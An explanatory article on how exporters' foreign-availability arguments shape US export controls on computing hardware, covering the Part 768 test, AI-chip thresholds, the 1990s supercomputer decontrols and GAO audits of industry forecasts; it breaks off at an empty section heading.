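# How chip industry arguments about foreign availability shape the limits of compute governance

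## What foreign availability means and how the law tests it

In US export control law, foreign availability means that a buyer subject to a US control can get a comparable product from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Exporters have cited it to oppose controls on supercomputers, encryption software, chipmaking tools and the chips that train and run AI systems. If they are right, the control costs US firms sales and protects nothing, but lifting a control on a mistaken claim gives the buyer something it could not otherwise have had. Officials have to judge whether exporters are right, though much of their information about foreign rivals comes from companies trying to sell their own products.

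### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter needs an export licence, or government permission for that particular export, to send one to a restricted destination. The Reagan administration moved this work out of Commerce's trade agency in 1985 to separate it from export promotion, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, a Congressional Research Service report (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021).

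Only 0.4% of US exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a licence in 2019. BIS approved about 85% of that year's 32,993 applications for physical goods, denied just over 1%, and returned the rest without a decision. Fergusson and colleagues attribute the low denial rate partly to exporters not applying when they know BIS would refuse the sale.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its review policies, so exporters know how it will approach a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no presumption either way. Whether a product needs a licence at all often depends on whether its performance is above a set threshold. For AI chips, the main measure is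 total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Removing a product from the control list, or raising its threshold, is called decontrol.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses performance levels to decide how strictly to review an application. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips to China get case-by-case review if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a set of conditions. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

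These limits are the main working tool of compute governance, which means controlling computing hardware and access to it to influence who can build and run powerful AI. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a few firms can make, so they are easier to control than software and data, which are easy to copy across a border. Some laws place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, but they bind only developers within a government's reach. A chip control can slow a developer abroad who answers to no US regulator, and the US government already has the lists, licensing staff and criminal penalties to enforce one. BIS has tied its chip controls to military uses of AI, such as faster and more accurate planning and decision-making. These controls work only if buyers cannot get the missing chips elsewhere.

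### Three arguments that exporters run together

The simplest claim is that the product is available abroad now. An exporter making this claim should be able to name the foreign product, show that it does the same job about as well, prove that it reaches the buyer, and give figures for how many units the supplier can make. All of this concerns the present, so an outsider with access to the market can check it.

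A second claim is that the control will create a foreign supplier that does not yet exist. Many companies argued a version of this after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. They told BIS that foreign customers would "design out" American products, which would do lasting harm to US firms and make the controls ineffective over time. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it had narrowed the rules partly to avoid encouraging such replacement, and that its licence reviews now considered how replaceable an item was. Evidence for this claim has to be a forecast, based on what rivals plan to invest, how long they need, and above all what they would have done without the control. A government that already subsidises its own chip industry may build the new supplier either way.

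Exporters also argue that selling chips abroad keeps buyers dependent on US technology. To support this, they would have to show that customers buy American chips instead of chips made in their own country, not in addition to them. They would also have to show that the customers' software and engineers stay tied to the American product, and that this dependence gives the United States something of value, such as the power to cut off supply later.

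An exporter's claim that good substitutes are already plentiful abroad is hard to reconcile with a claim that foreign customers depend on its product, because those customers could switch at any time. If they are dependent because substitutes are scarce or poor, the product is not available abroad in the relevant sense. The exporter can make both claims consistently by arguing that foreign hardware is comparable and that only habit and software keep customers from switching, but that is a narrower argument and needs its own evidence.

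The legal test considers only whether a foreign supply is available now. A supplier that exporters expect in five years does not meet it, and neither does a theory about dependence. Officials may still consider both when setting policy. Section 4811(3) of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires them to keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness, but that evaluation does not lead to a finding of foreign availability or a duty to decontrol.

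### The four criteria

The formal test is in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. The bureau's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out four criteria, and a claim must meet all of them.

A product is available in fact to a country if firms there produce it or the country can get it from a third country. Sales receipts, shipping documents, brochures and trade fair exhibits all count as evidence, though BIS usually wants several kinds for each criterion. The product must also come from a non-US source, meaning a supplier outside US jurisdiction. BIS looks at components because if a foreign machine needs licensed American parts, the US government can still stop the sale.

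To be of comparable quality, a foreign product must have the characteristics that the control list specifies for the American one. It must also be similar in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. That last requirement is important for AI chips. If the United States controls a chip because thousands of them together can train a large model, the comparison should cover how well the foreign chip works in large clusters, as well as its individual speed.

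Sufficient quantity is the amount that would make the control ineffective. For a group of "controlled countries" that includes China, BIS defines this as enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would make no significant contribution to its military potential. A control is ineffective if keeping it would not restrict the supply of items that could make such a contribution. A handful of foreign units on the market is therefore weak evidence of sufficient quantity. Lost revenue is not evidence of it, although a claimant may describe the economic cost in its submission.

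Part 768 gives no method for deciding how much of a country's demand for a general-purpose chip counts as military need. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion deliberately blurs the line between commercial firms and military programmes. On that view, military need could come close to total national demand, and only a very large foreign supplier could meet it. An official who counted only military laboratories and their contractors would reach a much smaller figure, which a modest supplier might be able to meet.

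An invented case shows how the criteria work together. A US firm makes a processor, the A1, and a company in a third country makes a rival, the B1. Independent tests find the two alike in speed, memory, reliability and performance in large clusters, so the B1 passes on quality. It contains no American parts, and its maker already ships to the controlled country. BIS estimates that the country's military programmes need 50,000 such processors a year. The B1 factory makes 12,000 a year, of which 4,000 go to customers elsewhere. The remaining 8,000 would cover 16% of the need. Without the control, American sales could supply the other 42,000, so the claim of foreign availability fails on quantity. If the factory made 60,000 a year and still sent 4,000 elsewhere, the claim would succeed.

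### Who files, who recommends and who decides

Any party may ask for decontrol at any time by submitting relevant and credible evidence, which BIS calls "reasonable evidence". If BIS denies a company a licence on national security grounds, the company has 90 days to claim foreign availability for that sale. A technical advisory committee, a standing group of industry and government members that advises BIS, may certify that an item in its field is available to a controlled country. The Secretary of Commerce may also open a review unprompted.

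Once BIS accepts a claim, it publishes a notice, asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information, and gathers its own evidence. It must then base its recommendation on the evidence, and if the evidence demonstrates all four criteria, it must recommend a finding that foreign availability exists. The Secretary of Commerce decides within four months for a company's claim and within 90 days for a committee's certification.

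A positive finding leads to decontrol, or to approval of the disputed licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President intervenes. Approval of a single licence covers only the quantities in the application, and the Secretary will not allow a series of such licences to amount to decontrol. BIS may also revisit a finding when conditions change in either direction.

The President can keep a control despite a positive finding by issuing a national security override. Under *Procedures* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, an override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the foreign availability. The President may extend the override by up to twelve months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement. A claimant can appeal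 against a negative finding but not an override.

### From the 1977 amendments to the 2018 act

Congress first addressed foreign availability in 1969. US export controls were then stricter than those the Western allies had agreed through COCOM, their Cold War coordinating committee, and US companies complained of losing business to European and Japanese competitors. The Export Administration Act of 1969 let the President keep controlling goods that were available elsewhere but required the administration to report its reasons to Congress, as Fergusson and colleagues recount.

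Eight years later Congress turned that reporting duty into a limit on presidential power. Section 103 of the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977* barred national security controls on goods that the President found to be available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and in comparable quality. The President could keep such a control only if he had adequate evidence that its absence would harm national security, and he had to describe that evidence to Congress. He also had to take steps to start negotiations with the supplier countries to end the availability, though Section 103 set no deadline for the talks to succeed.

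The Export Administration Act of 1979 replaced the 1969 law. Part 768 is based on section 5(f) of the 1979 act, which covers companies' claims and the Secretary's own reviews, and section 5(h), which covers the advisory committees. The act expired for the last time in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The 2018 law repealed all but a few sections of the 1979 act, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2020).

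The 2018 policy statement is much softer on foreign availability than the 1977 rule. In section 4811(6) of the U.S. Code, Congress observed that unilateral controls, which the United States applies alone, are usually less effective at keeping a product from buyers when foreign suppliers sell it widely. It added that the government should use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. The paragraph contains no claim procedure, no deadline and no duty to negotiate. Companies cited the act's preference for multilateral controls against the October 2022 rules and warned that foreign products would undercut a unilateral control. BIS answered that the act allows it to move first where national security warrants it.

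### Whether Part 768 still binds anyone

Part 768 has outlasted the 1979 act under which it was made. Section 4826 keeps rules made under that act and in effect on August 13, 2018 in place until the government modifies or revokes them using its new authority. In 2021, Fergusson and colleagues listed foreign availability as a possible ground for reversing a licence denial, and Part 768 was still in the regulations in late June 2026. The best reading is that the procedure still binds BIS and the Secretary, although section 4826 is a general clause that does not mention Part 768.

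The duty to assess foreign availability claims binds BIS less firmly than it once did, because it now rests on a regulation that BIS can rewrite without going to Congress and without the usual period for public comment. The regulation is also outdated. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all now NATO members, and it sends some findings for review to COCOM, which dissolved in 1994. The procedure can lead to decontrol, as it did in 2015 for certain etching equipment used in chipmaking, but that was under the old statute.

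The larger doubt for AI chips is whether Part 768 covers the controls on them. It applies only to the extent that BIS controls an item for national security purposes. The 2026 policy on advanced chips is in a section of the regulations headed "Regional stability", a category that Fergusson and colleagues place among foreign policy controls. A successful claim under Part 768 would not by itself remove a control of that kind. An exporter could reply that the heading should not decide the matter, because BIS has justified its chip rules on national security grounds from the start. The wording of Part 768 does not settle this. Some chipmaking tools are controlled for both national security and regional stability, so a finding of foreign availability could remove the first control and leave the second in place.

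### The same-function clause in the chip rules

Chip exporters have another route outside Part 768. Section 744.23 of the regulations restricts exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, for certain end uses, including supercomputers, the production of advanced chips and the building of chipmaking equipment. Licence applications for those countries normally face a presumption of denial. Under paragraph (d)(3)(ii), however, an application gets case-by-case review if a foreign-made item performs the same function and does not itself need a licence under the section.

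The clause was more generous when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in October 2023. Exporters then had a presumption of approval if they could show that an equivalent foreign-made item outside US export jurisdiction was available. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* shows that by February 2025 the agency had replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. It had also dropped the word "available" and widened the range of foreign items that count. An item within US jurisdiction now qualifies if section 744.23 does not require a licence for it. BIS kept this wording in its January 2026 rule easing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

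An exporter has less to prove here than under Part 768. Paragraph (d)(3)(ii) has no quantity requirement and no standard of comparable quality, and section 744.23 does not define "the same function". A slow foreign chip and a fast American one both multiply matrices, so on a loose reading almost any rival product would qualify. Meeting the test also gains the exporter less, because officials can still refuse after weighing the level of the technology, the customer, the exporter's compliance plans and any existing contracts. The section does not require them to publish a finding about foreign supply, and a refusal does not oblige the President to negotiate with anyone.

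## Supercomputers in 1995 and 1996: a commissioned study and its audit

A US administration can decontrol a product without first finding that it is available abroad. The Clinton administration did so for powerful computers in January 1996, relying heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from three researchers. Their main argument was about controllability, meaning whether a government can in practice keep a product from a buyer. A computer may be uncontrollable even if no foreign company makes anything like it, because too many American machines are in circulation to track. In 1998, congressional auditors found little foreign availability and concluded that the researchers had not shown the American machines to be uncontrollable.

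### A threshold that computer makers had outgrown

US computer controls in the 1990s used a single measure of speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the speed of a machine's processors, the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gives a rating of about 408 MTOPS for a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip. The measure was only a rough guide to usefulness. Two machines with the same rating could perform very differently on a given task if one had too little memory or slow links between its processors, and the formula could not rate a network of separate computers at all.

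The United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer controls since 1984, and in 1991 they set the threshold at 195 MTOPS. Workstation makers soon had products above it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the study behind the 1996 decision, describes an employee of Silicon Graphics challenging President Clinton to lift the limit when he visited the company in early 1993. That September an interdepartmental committee on export promotion proposed a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. After negotiating with Japan, the administration settled on 1,500 in February 1994, and a year later it began another review.

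### The four tiers of January 1996

Clinton announced the result of that review in October 1995, and the new rules took effect the following January. They sorted countries into four tiers by how much each country worried US security officials.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
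| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

China, Russia, India and Pakistan were all in tier 3. The threshold for civilian buyers in those countries rose from 1,500 to 7,000 MTOPS, but for military and weapons-related buyers it rose only to 2,000. Exporters now had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had. Some officials and company staff told GAO that firms lacked the information to do this, particularly in China.

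Worldwide, licence approvals for these computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, US firms shipped 77 machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS to China, 28 to Russia and 19 to India. Only one of these, a Russian order, had an individual licence. Some exporters broke even the relaxed rules, sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. Congress had already responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, giving officials ten days to object. The thresholds still rose again from 1999.

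### How the researchers found a lower bound

Seymour Goodman, a professor at the University of Arizona with a fellowship at Stanford, and his two co-authors had about three months in 1995 for the study. The Commerce Department paid for it, with further support from the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation.

They reasoned that computer controls make sense only if some important military tasks need powerful computers, countries of concern have the skill to use them, and the computers have features that let a government control them. They derived a range for the threshold from the first and last of these conditions. Setting the threshold above that range would release computers that important military tasks require, while setting it below would leave officials trying to enforce controls that can't be enforced.

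The lower bound of the range was the higher of two figures. The first was the power of the best machines that countries of concern could build or buy without Western suppliers. This is close to foreign availability, although the authors did not ask how many such machines a country could get. The second was the power of the best Western machine that governments could no longer effectively control. Goodman and colleagues found that the second figure had overtaken the first. Russian projects had run out of money, and Chinese and Indian designers were building on Western chips and trailing Western makers by months or years. American machines therefore set the lower bound, and the case for decontrol did not depend on any foreign supplier.

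The study judged whether a machine was uncontrollable by its size, age and price, how many units existed, who sold them and how easily an owner could upgrade one. In March 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics' PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could import the small version, which fell below the threshold, and later add processor boards without the maker knowing. The company had sold thousands of machines in its Challenge series, many of them through dealers, and a second-hand market would form as the first owners replaced theirs. To allow time for that market to form, the study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale.

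On that assumption, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and the authors expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. To set the upper end of the range, they interviewed military users and used Defense Department data on roughly 700 applications. One group of applications needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included weather forecasting for military operations, needed at least 10,000. Very few needed between 4,000 and 7,000, so raising the threshold from 4,000 to 7,000 would let few additional military applications run on uncontrolled computers. The authors saw no compelling reason to set it higher immediately.

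Officials adopted only part of this. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 came from the study, although by the study's figures governments could still have controlled machines between 4,800 and 7,000 MTOPS for most of 1996. The 2,000 limit for military buyers was less than half the level the study described as enforceable. Officials told GAO they had chosen it to be conservative, but had no documents showing how they arrived at it.

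### What came from the companies

Much of the evidence for the lower bound came from computer makers. Goodman and colleagues list 14 companies, including Cray Research, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Silicon Graphics and Sun, among those who supplied background information or read drafts. They also relied on company estimates of how many machines must be installed before tracking becomes difficult, which ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

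William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the study by saying that firms had also given the authors confidential data on sales and competition. The data were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a September 1998 hearing.

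The authors relied much less on industry for the upper end of the range, and they reported facts that did not help the companies. Cray and Silicon Graphics, for instance, were confident that they still knew where nearly all of their machines were, but they could not know whether an owner had upgraded one.

Goodman and colleagues also did not accept the boldest claim in the debate, that officials should set the threshold no lower than the combined power of a cluster of linked workstations. In January 1995 the Computer Systems Technical Advisory Committee had proposed a formula that assumed such clusters would run at 75% efficiency. Goodman and colleagues thought this too optimistic except for the tasks that divide most easily into separate parts. Because clusters did badly at tasks such as weather prediction, they based the lower bound on single machines. They also suggested that those who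 most wanted looser controls should bear some of the burden of proving that particular military tasks no longer needed controllable computers.

The concept of controllability also predates the contract. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) used the word in the subtitle of a chapter by American and Russian specialists.

Senator Fred Thompson nevertheless told the hearing that the study seemed to rest on commercial interests more than anything else. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings, was asked whether industry pressure explained the tier 3 limits. He speculated that strong pressure would have produced a limit above 2,000 MTOPS. He overlooked the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers, which covered almost all the sales to China, Russia and India.

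### GAO's survey of foreign suppliers

GAO measured foreign supply against the 1979 act's definition of foreign availability. Its staff gathered data from manufacturers in Japan and Europe and visited the overseas offices of US firms. They found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated sales outside the United States and competed mainly with one another. Because those subsidiaries had to obey US controls, their sales did not count as foreign availability.

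Three Japanese companies competed worldwide. Two said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. The third, Fujitsu, reported some sales only by region, so GAO could not tell whether any of them went to tier 3 countries. A German company had made a few tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS. A British firm that could build such machines had never sold one outside the European Union. Officials in all three countries said their governments had controls similar to the American ones. In a companion audit published the same day, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO reported that US exporters could not identify any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign vendor.

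Computers built in tier 3 countries made little difference to availability. China's Galaxy and Dawning computers probably ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's Param at about 2,000. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. China had announced a Galaxy of 13,000 MTOPS, but US officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions.

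Reinsch conceded at the hearing that this was probably a fair judgement under the statutory test, but argued that GAO had answered the wrong question. He said a weapons programme might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten, so China did not have to rival IBM to defeat a control. Part 768 weakens this objection because it already defines sufficient quantity by military need, so ten machines would be enough if the military needed only ten. Reinsch would still have had to show that the Chinese machines were good enough, and GAO's figures suggest that most were well short of 7,000 MTOPS.

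His argument was stronger on American machines already abroad. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers for sale, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. German and British officials confirmed to GAO that their governments did not enforce US re-export rules on unlicensed American computers. GAO could not establish whether anyone had re-exported such machines improperly.

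Reinsch also predicted that if controls shut US firms out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. He argued, in effect, that controls create foreign suppliers, but he gave no investment plans or production figures to support this. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, another part of the executive branch, told GAO that the United States was itself helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and their parts.

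### Two gaps in the study, and the replies

GAO's first criticism was that Goodman and colleagues had called machines uncontrollable without empirical evidence or analysis. Their definition of the term depended partly on whether government and industry were still willing to pay for tracking, but they had not estimated what tracking cost. Senator Thad Cochran asked whether unwillingness to pay could by itself make a computer uncontrollable. Johnson agreed that one could read the definition that way.

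In their response, which GAO's staff relayed to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the authors said they considered their evidence sufficient. They were less sure how precise their definition was and admitted that they had not fully met its terms. Reinsch argued in defence that market developments had since confirmed their forecast.

GAO overstated its case, because the authors did present evidence on prices, upgrades, sales channels and numbers sold. But GAO was right to criticize the step from those facts to a particular threshold. That step matters because US firms exported far fewer machines at higher ratings. Between January 1996 and September 1997, GAO counted 2,310 exports rated between 2,000 and 2,999 MTOPS but only 268 rated between 5,000 and 6,999. By the companies' estimates, 268 machines are barely enough to make tracking difficult. Machines sold within the United States,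 and smaller ones that an owner could upgrade, would raise the number, but neither the authors nor Commerce published a count of them. The websites that Reinsch's staff found also support a threshold somewhat above 2,000 better than one of 7,000.

There was also little evidence that machines had been diverted. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an American computer in breach of the rules, and they provided none. But this is weak evidence that the rules were followed, because inspectors usually confirmed only that a machine was where it should be, and China refused such visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

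By then, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had proposed a partial remedy in their April 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. According to GAO, the study proposed that officials review each computer at the highest performance it could reach, whatever its configuration when shipped. This would prevent buyers from escaping review by importing a small version and adding processors. If a change in licensing procedure could bring some machines back under control, the rules were part of the reason those machines had been uncontrollable.

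The second criticism concerned military use. The sponsors had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with powerful computers, but the authors wrote almost entirely about American uses. They included a table roughly indicating other countries' abilities and left the full judgement to policymakers and intelligence agencies. Goodman told GAO that the government had not collected the data he needed, and Johnson accepted that only the government could have supplied them. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the officials who relaxed the controls without that assessment.

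The Defense Department rejected it in a letter that Senator Carl Levin read at the hearing. The department said it had used the study as one of many inputs, had taken the security risks into account, and had identified military applications needing various levels of computing power. It added that computers below the tier 3 threshold were widely available around the world. Johnson thought this last point was probably true below 2,000 MTOPS, though he had no data on it.

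The intelligence agencies had ranked countries by their general proliferation record, and Defense's list of applications described how the United States used computers. GAO reviewed both inputs and found that neither showed what China or India might do with a machine of a given power. The Defense official who had overseen the matter told GAO that nobody had asked the department for a threat assessment. The National Security Council refused GAO access to its papers, so a fuller analysis may exist, but GAO's criticism is sound on the evidence that Defense offered.

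Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already had relevant information in 1995, but Commerce acknowledged that policymakers had not received it. Energy completed a formal study in June 1998, after a House committee asked for one, and concluded that powerful computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. India and Pakistan had just carried out nuclear tests, and the resulting data could help them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

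Reinsch argued that the United States had built its own arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that test data, software and manufacturing skill mattered more than computing power. The Energy Department agreed that test data was important, and India and Pakistan now had it. From January 1996 until the notification rule took effect in February 1998, civilian buyers in both countries could import any computer in that range without US officials reviewing the sale.

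## Computer thresholds from 1999 to 2006: relief based on industry forecasts

Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the computer threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3, the group that included China, Russia and India, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Congress required a written justification for each change. The two administrations increasingly based these justifications on what computer makers expected to sell soon. In 2002 GAO checked one of the forecasts against the market and found it wrong.

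### What section 1211 required

The requirement came from section 1211 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which also made exporters notify the Commerce Department before tier 3 sales. To raise the notification level, the President had to send four congressional committees a report. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, an entry in a legal database, reproduces the three subjects it had to cover:

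- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The President then had to wait six months before the new level took effect, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

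Unlike Part 768, section 1211 set no standard for the answers. A President who reported no foreign supply could still raise the level once the wait was over, unless Congress passed a law to stop it. The wait applied only to the notification level, so the President could raise the licence threshold at once, as Clinton did for civilian buyers in July 1999.

A notification level below the licence threshold gave officials a chance to stop sales that would otherwise have needed no licence. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, testimony on behalf of GAO, Westin (2001) counted 3,764 completed notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Officials asked for a licence application in 204 of these cases and approved only 39 of them, though they returned some of the others because information was missing. From March 2001 the two levels were the same, which ended this early review.

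### Five increases in thirty months

The table shows the licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3. Military buyers had a lower one until August 2000, when Clinton set the same threshold for both.

| Announced | Old level (MTOPS) | New level (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 7,000 | 12,300 | Computers with up to eight processors were becoming too common to control |
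| February 2000 | 12,300 | 20,000 | Chips that the industry expected to mass-produce within six months |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 | The power that clusters of linked computers would reach by the end of 2001 |
| January 2002 | 85,000 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips expected in early 2002 |

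In July 1999 the Clinton administration still pointed to foreign supply, naming German and Japanese firms that made powerful computers. This was weak evidence, because both governments had similar controls, and the 1998 follow-up study by Goodman and his colleagues had found that US companies and their partners dominated the world market for mid-range and high-end machines. The administration set the new limits at 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones, slightly above the forecast performance of computers using Intel's next Pentium. GAO reported that the chip, due in mid-2000, would give 6,250 MTOPS in a four-processor computer and 12,251 in an eight-processor one.

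For both changes in 2000, officials used industry figures on chips due within six months, according to GAO. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The administration expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and set the threshold just above that. In January 2001 it looked almost a year ahead, using a Defense Department projection for clusters.

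Regulators had a practical reason to use forecasts when setting the notification level. Changes to it took effect only after a six-month wait, by which time a level matched to current computers could be out of date. This reason did not apply to the licence threshold for civilian buyers, which could be changed without a wait.

The administration argued in 1999 that computers below the new limits were "widely available" and therefore uncontrollable, but no law or regulation defined either term. The Defense Department told GAO that firms would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions. An industry study that the department itself had used forecast about 550,000 four-processor and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems for 2000. In 1995, computer makers' highest estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult were several thousand. Even the study's figures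 were far above that, so the administration may have been right. But most of the sales would be in the United States and friendly countries, and owners of eight-processor machines had to go back to the manufacturer to add a Pentium III chip. GAO asked Commerce to define the terms so that Congress could check such claims, and Commerce replied that the terms required judgement.

### Military uses

The administrations told Congress much less about what foreign militaries might do with the computers. In July 1999 the Clinton administration described military uses in general terms and did not assess their effect on US security. It argued that the US armed forces depended on a strong American computer industry. In August 2000 it mentioned 22 of the 172 military applications that the 1998 study had listed for computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. The Defense officials responsible said their agency lacked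 the resources for its own review. They also relied on the 1998 study to say that most tier 3 countries could not make military use of such machines, although the study stated that it lacked the information to judge this.

As the thresholds rose, computers below them could run nearly all the known applications. Westin pointed out that computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 applications in the 1998 study. Computers at 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing requirements. Defense officials told GAO that they had based that level on the market and on what they thought the government could control, not on military uses.

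Defense later objected that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. That is a fair objection to the wording of section 1211, but it does not explain why the administrations made no assessment for China or Russia. The Energy Department had produced such an assessment for nuclear weapons in April 2001, and it concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers.

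The argument from industrial strength had some force as a long-term concern, because the armed forces were buying more and more commercial technology. But the sales at stake were small. About 6% of US exports of powerful computers went to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. In 2004, about 3% of US exports of computers and components went to China, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

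### The Itanium forecast

In December 2001 the Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002. It named ten manufacturers, five of them foreign.

The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of US computer companies and trade associations, had requested a higher threshold in an August 2001 letter. Defense officials told GAO that industry representatives had said the servers would flood the market in early 2002. The representatives had also said that China was the important market in the long term, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed the same.

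Commerce did not do a foreign availability assessment. Its officials explained that the industry had "made its case informally", and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. Staff looked at manufacturers' websites, but GAO found that the material they collected added little to the coalition's letter. Commerce replied that it had also met individual companies, talked to the intelligence agencies and consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee over three years. Companies had seats on that committee, so much of this evidence also came from the industry. Commerce also said it had completed a market analysis, but gave GAO no documents to show this.

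GAO then contacted the ten manufacturers and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making a 32-chip Itanium server. The others did not plan to introduce one that year, and some had no plans to introduce one at all, citing a lack of software and demand. A market research firm's data showed that nobody had shipped one in the first quarter of 2002. IT World Canada, a trade publication, reported that Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had released no server with more than 16 of the chips. If the rating scales with the number of chips, a 16-chip machine would rate about 95,000 MTOPS, slightly above the old threshold.

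Unisys stood to gain most directly from the new level, and its director of government affairs was one of the two chairmen of the coalition that asked for it. That does not show that the coalition misled anyone, and Unisys did have a real product.

The warning about foreign competitors was also weak. None of the five foreign firms made the server, and all would have needed an American chip to build one. Japan, the other leading exporter of powerful computers, sold none above the old threshold to China, Russia or India in 2001, according to the Defense Department. US firms applied for 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS that year and received 15, six of them for China.

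Foreign rivals were also formally subject to stricter limits, because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country forum that replaced COCOM, had agreed on a control level of 28,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department answered that most members wanted to drop computer controls altogether.

Commerce conceded that the market might not have developed as quickly as expected. Large Itanium systems did appear later. TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful computers, lists a Hewlett-Packard system with 736 Itanium 2 cores installed in 2006. GAO's work ended in July 2002, so it does not show how many 32-chip servers companies eventually sold. But the administration's claim was about early 2002, and the evidence clearly shows that it was wrong. The threshold stayed at 190,000 MTOPS because section 1211 did not require the President to revisit a level when the forecast behind it failed.

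### Clusters and ordinary computers

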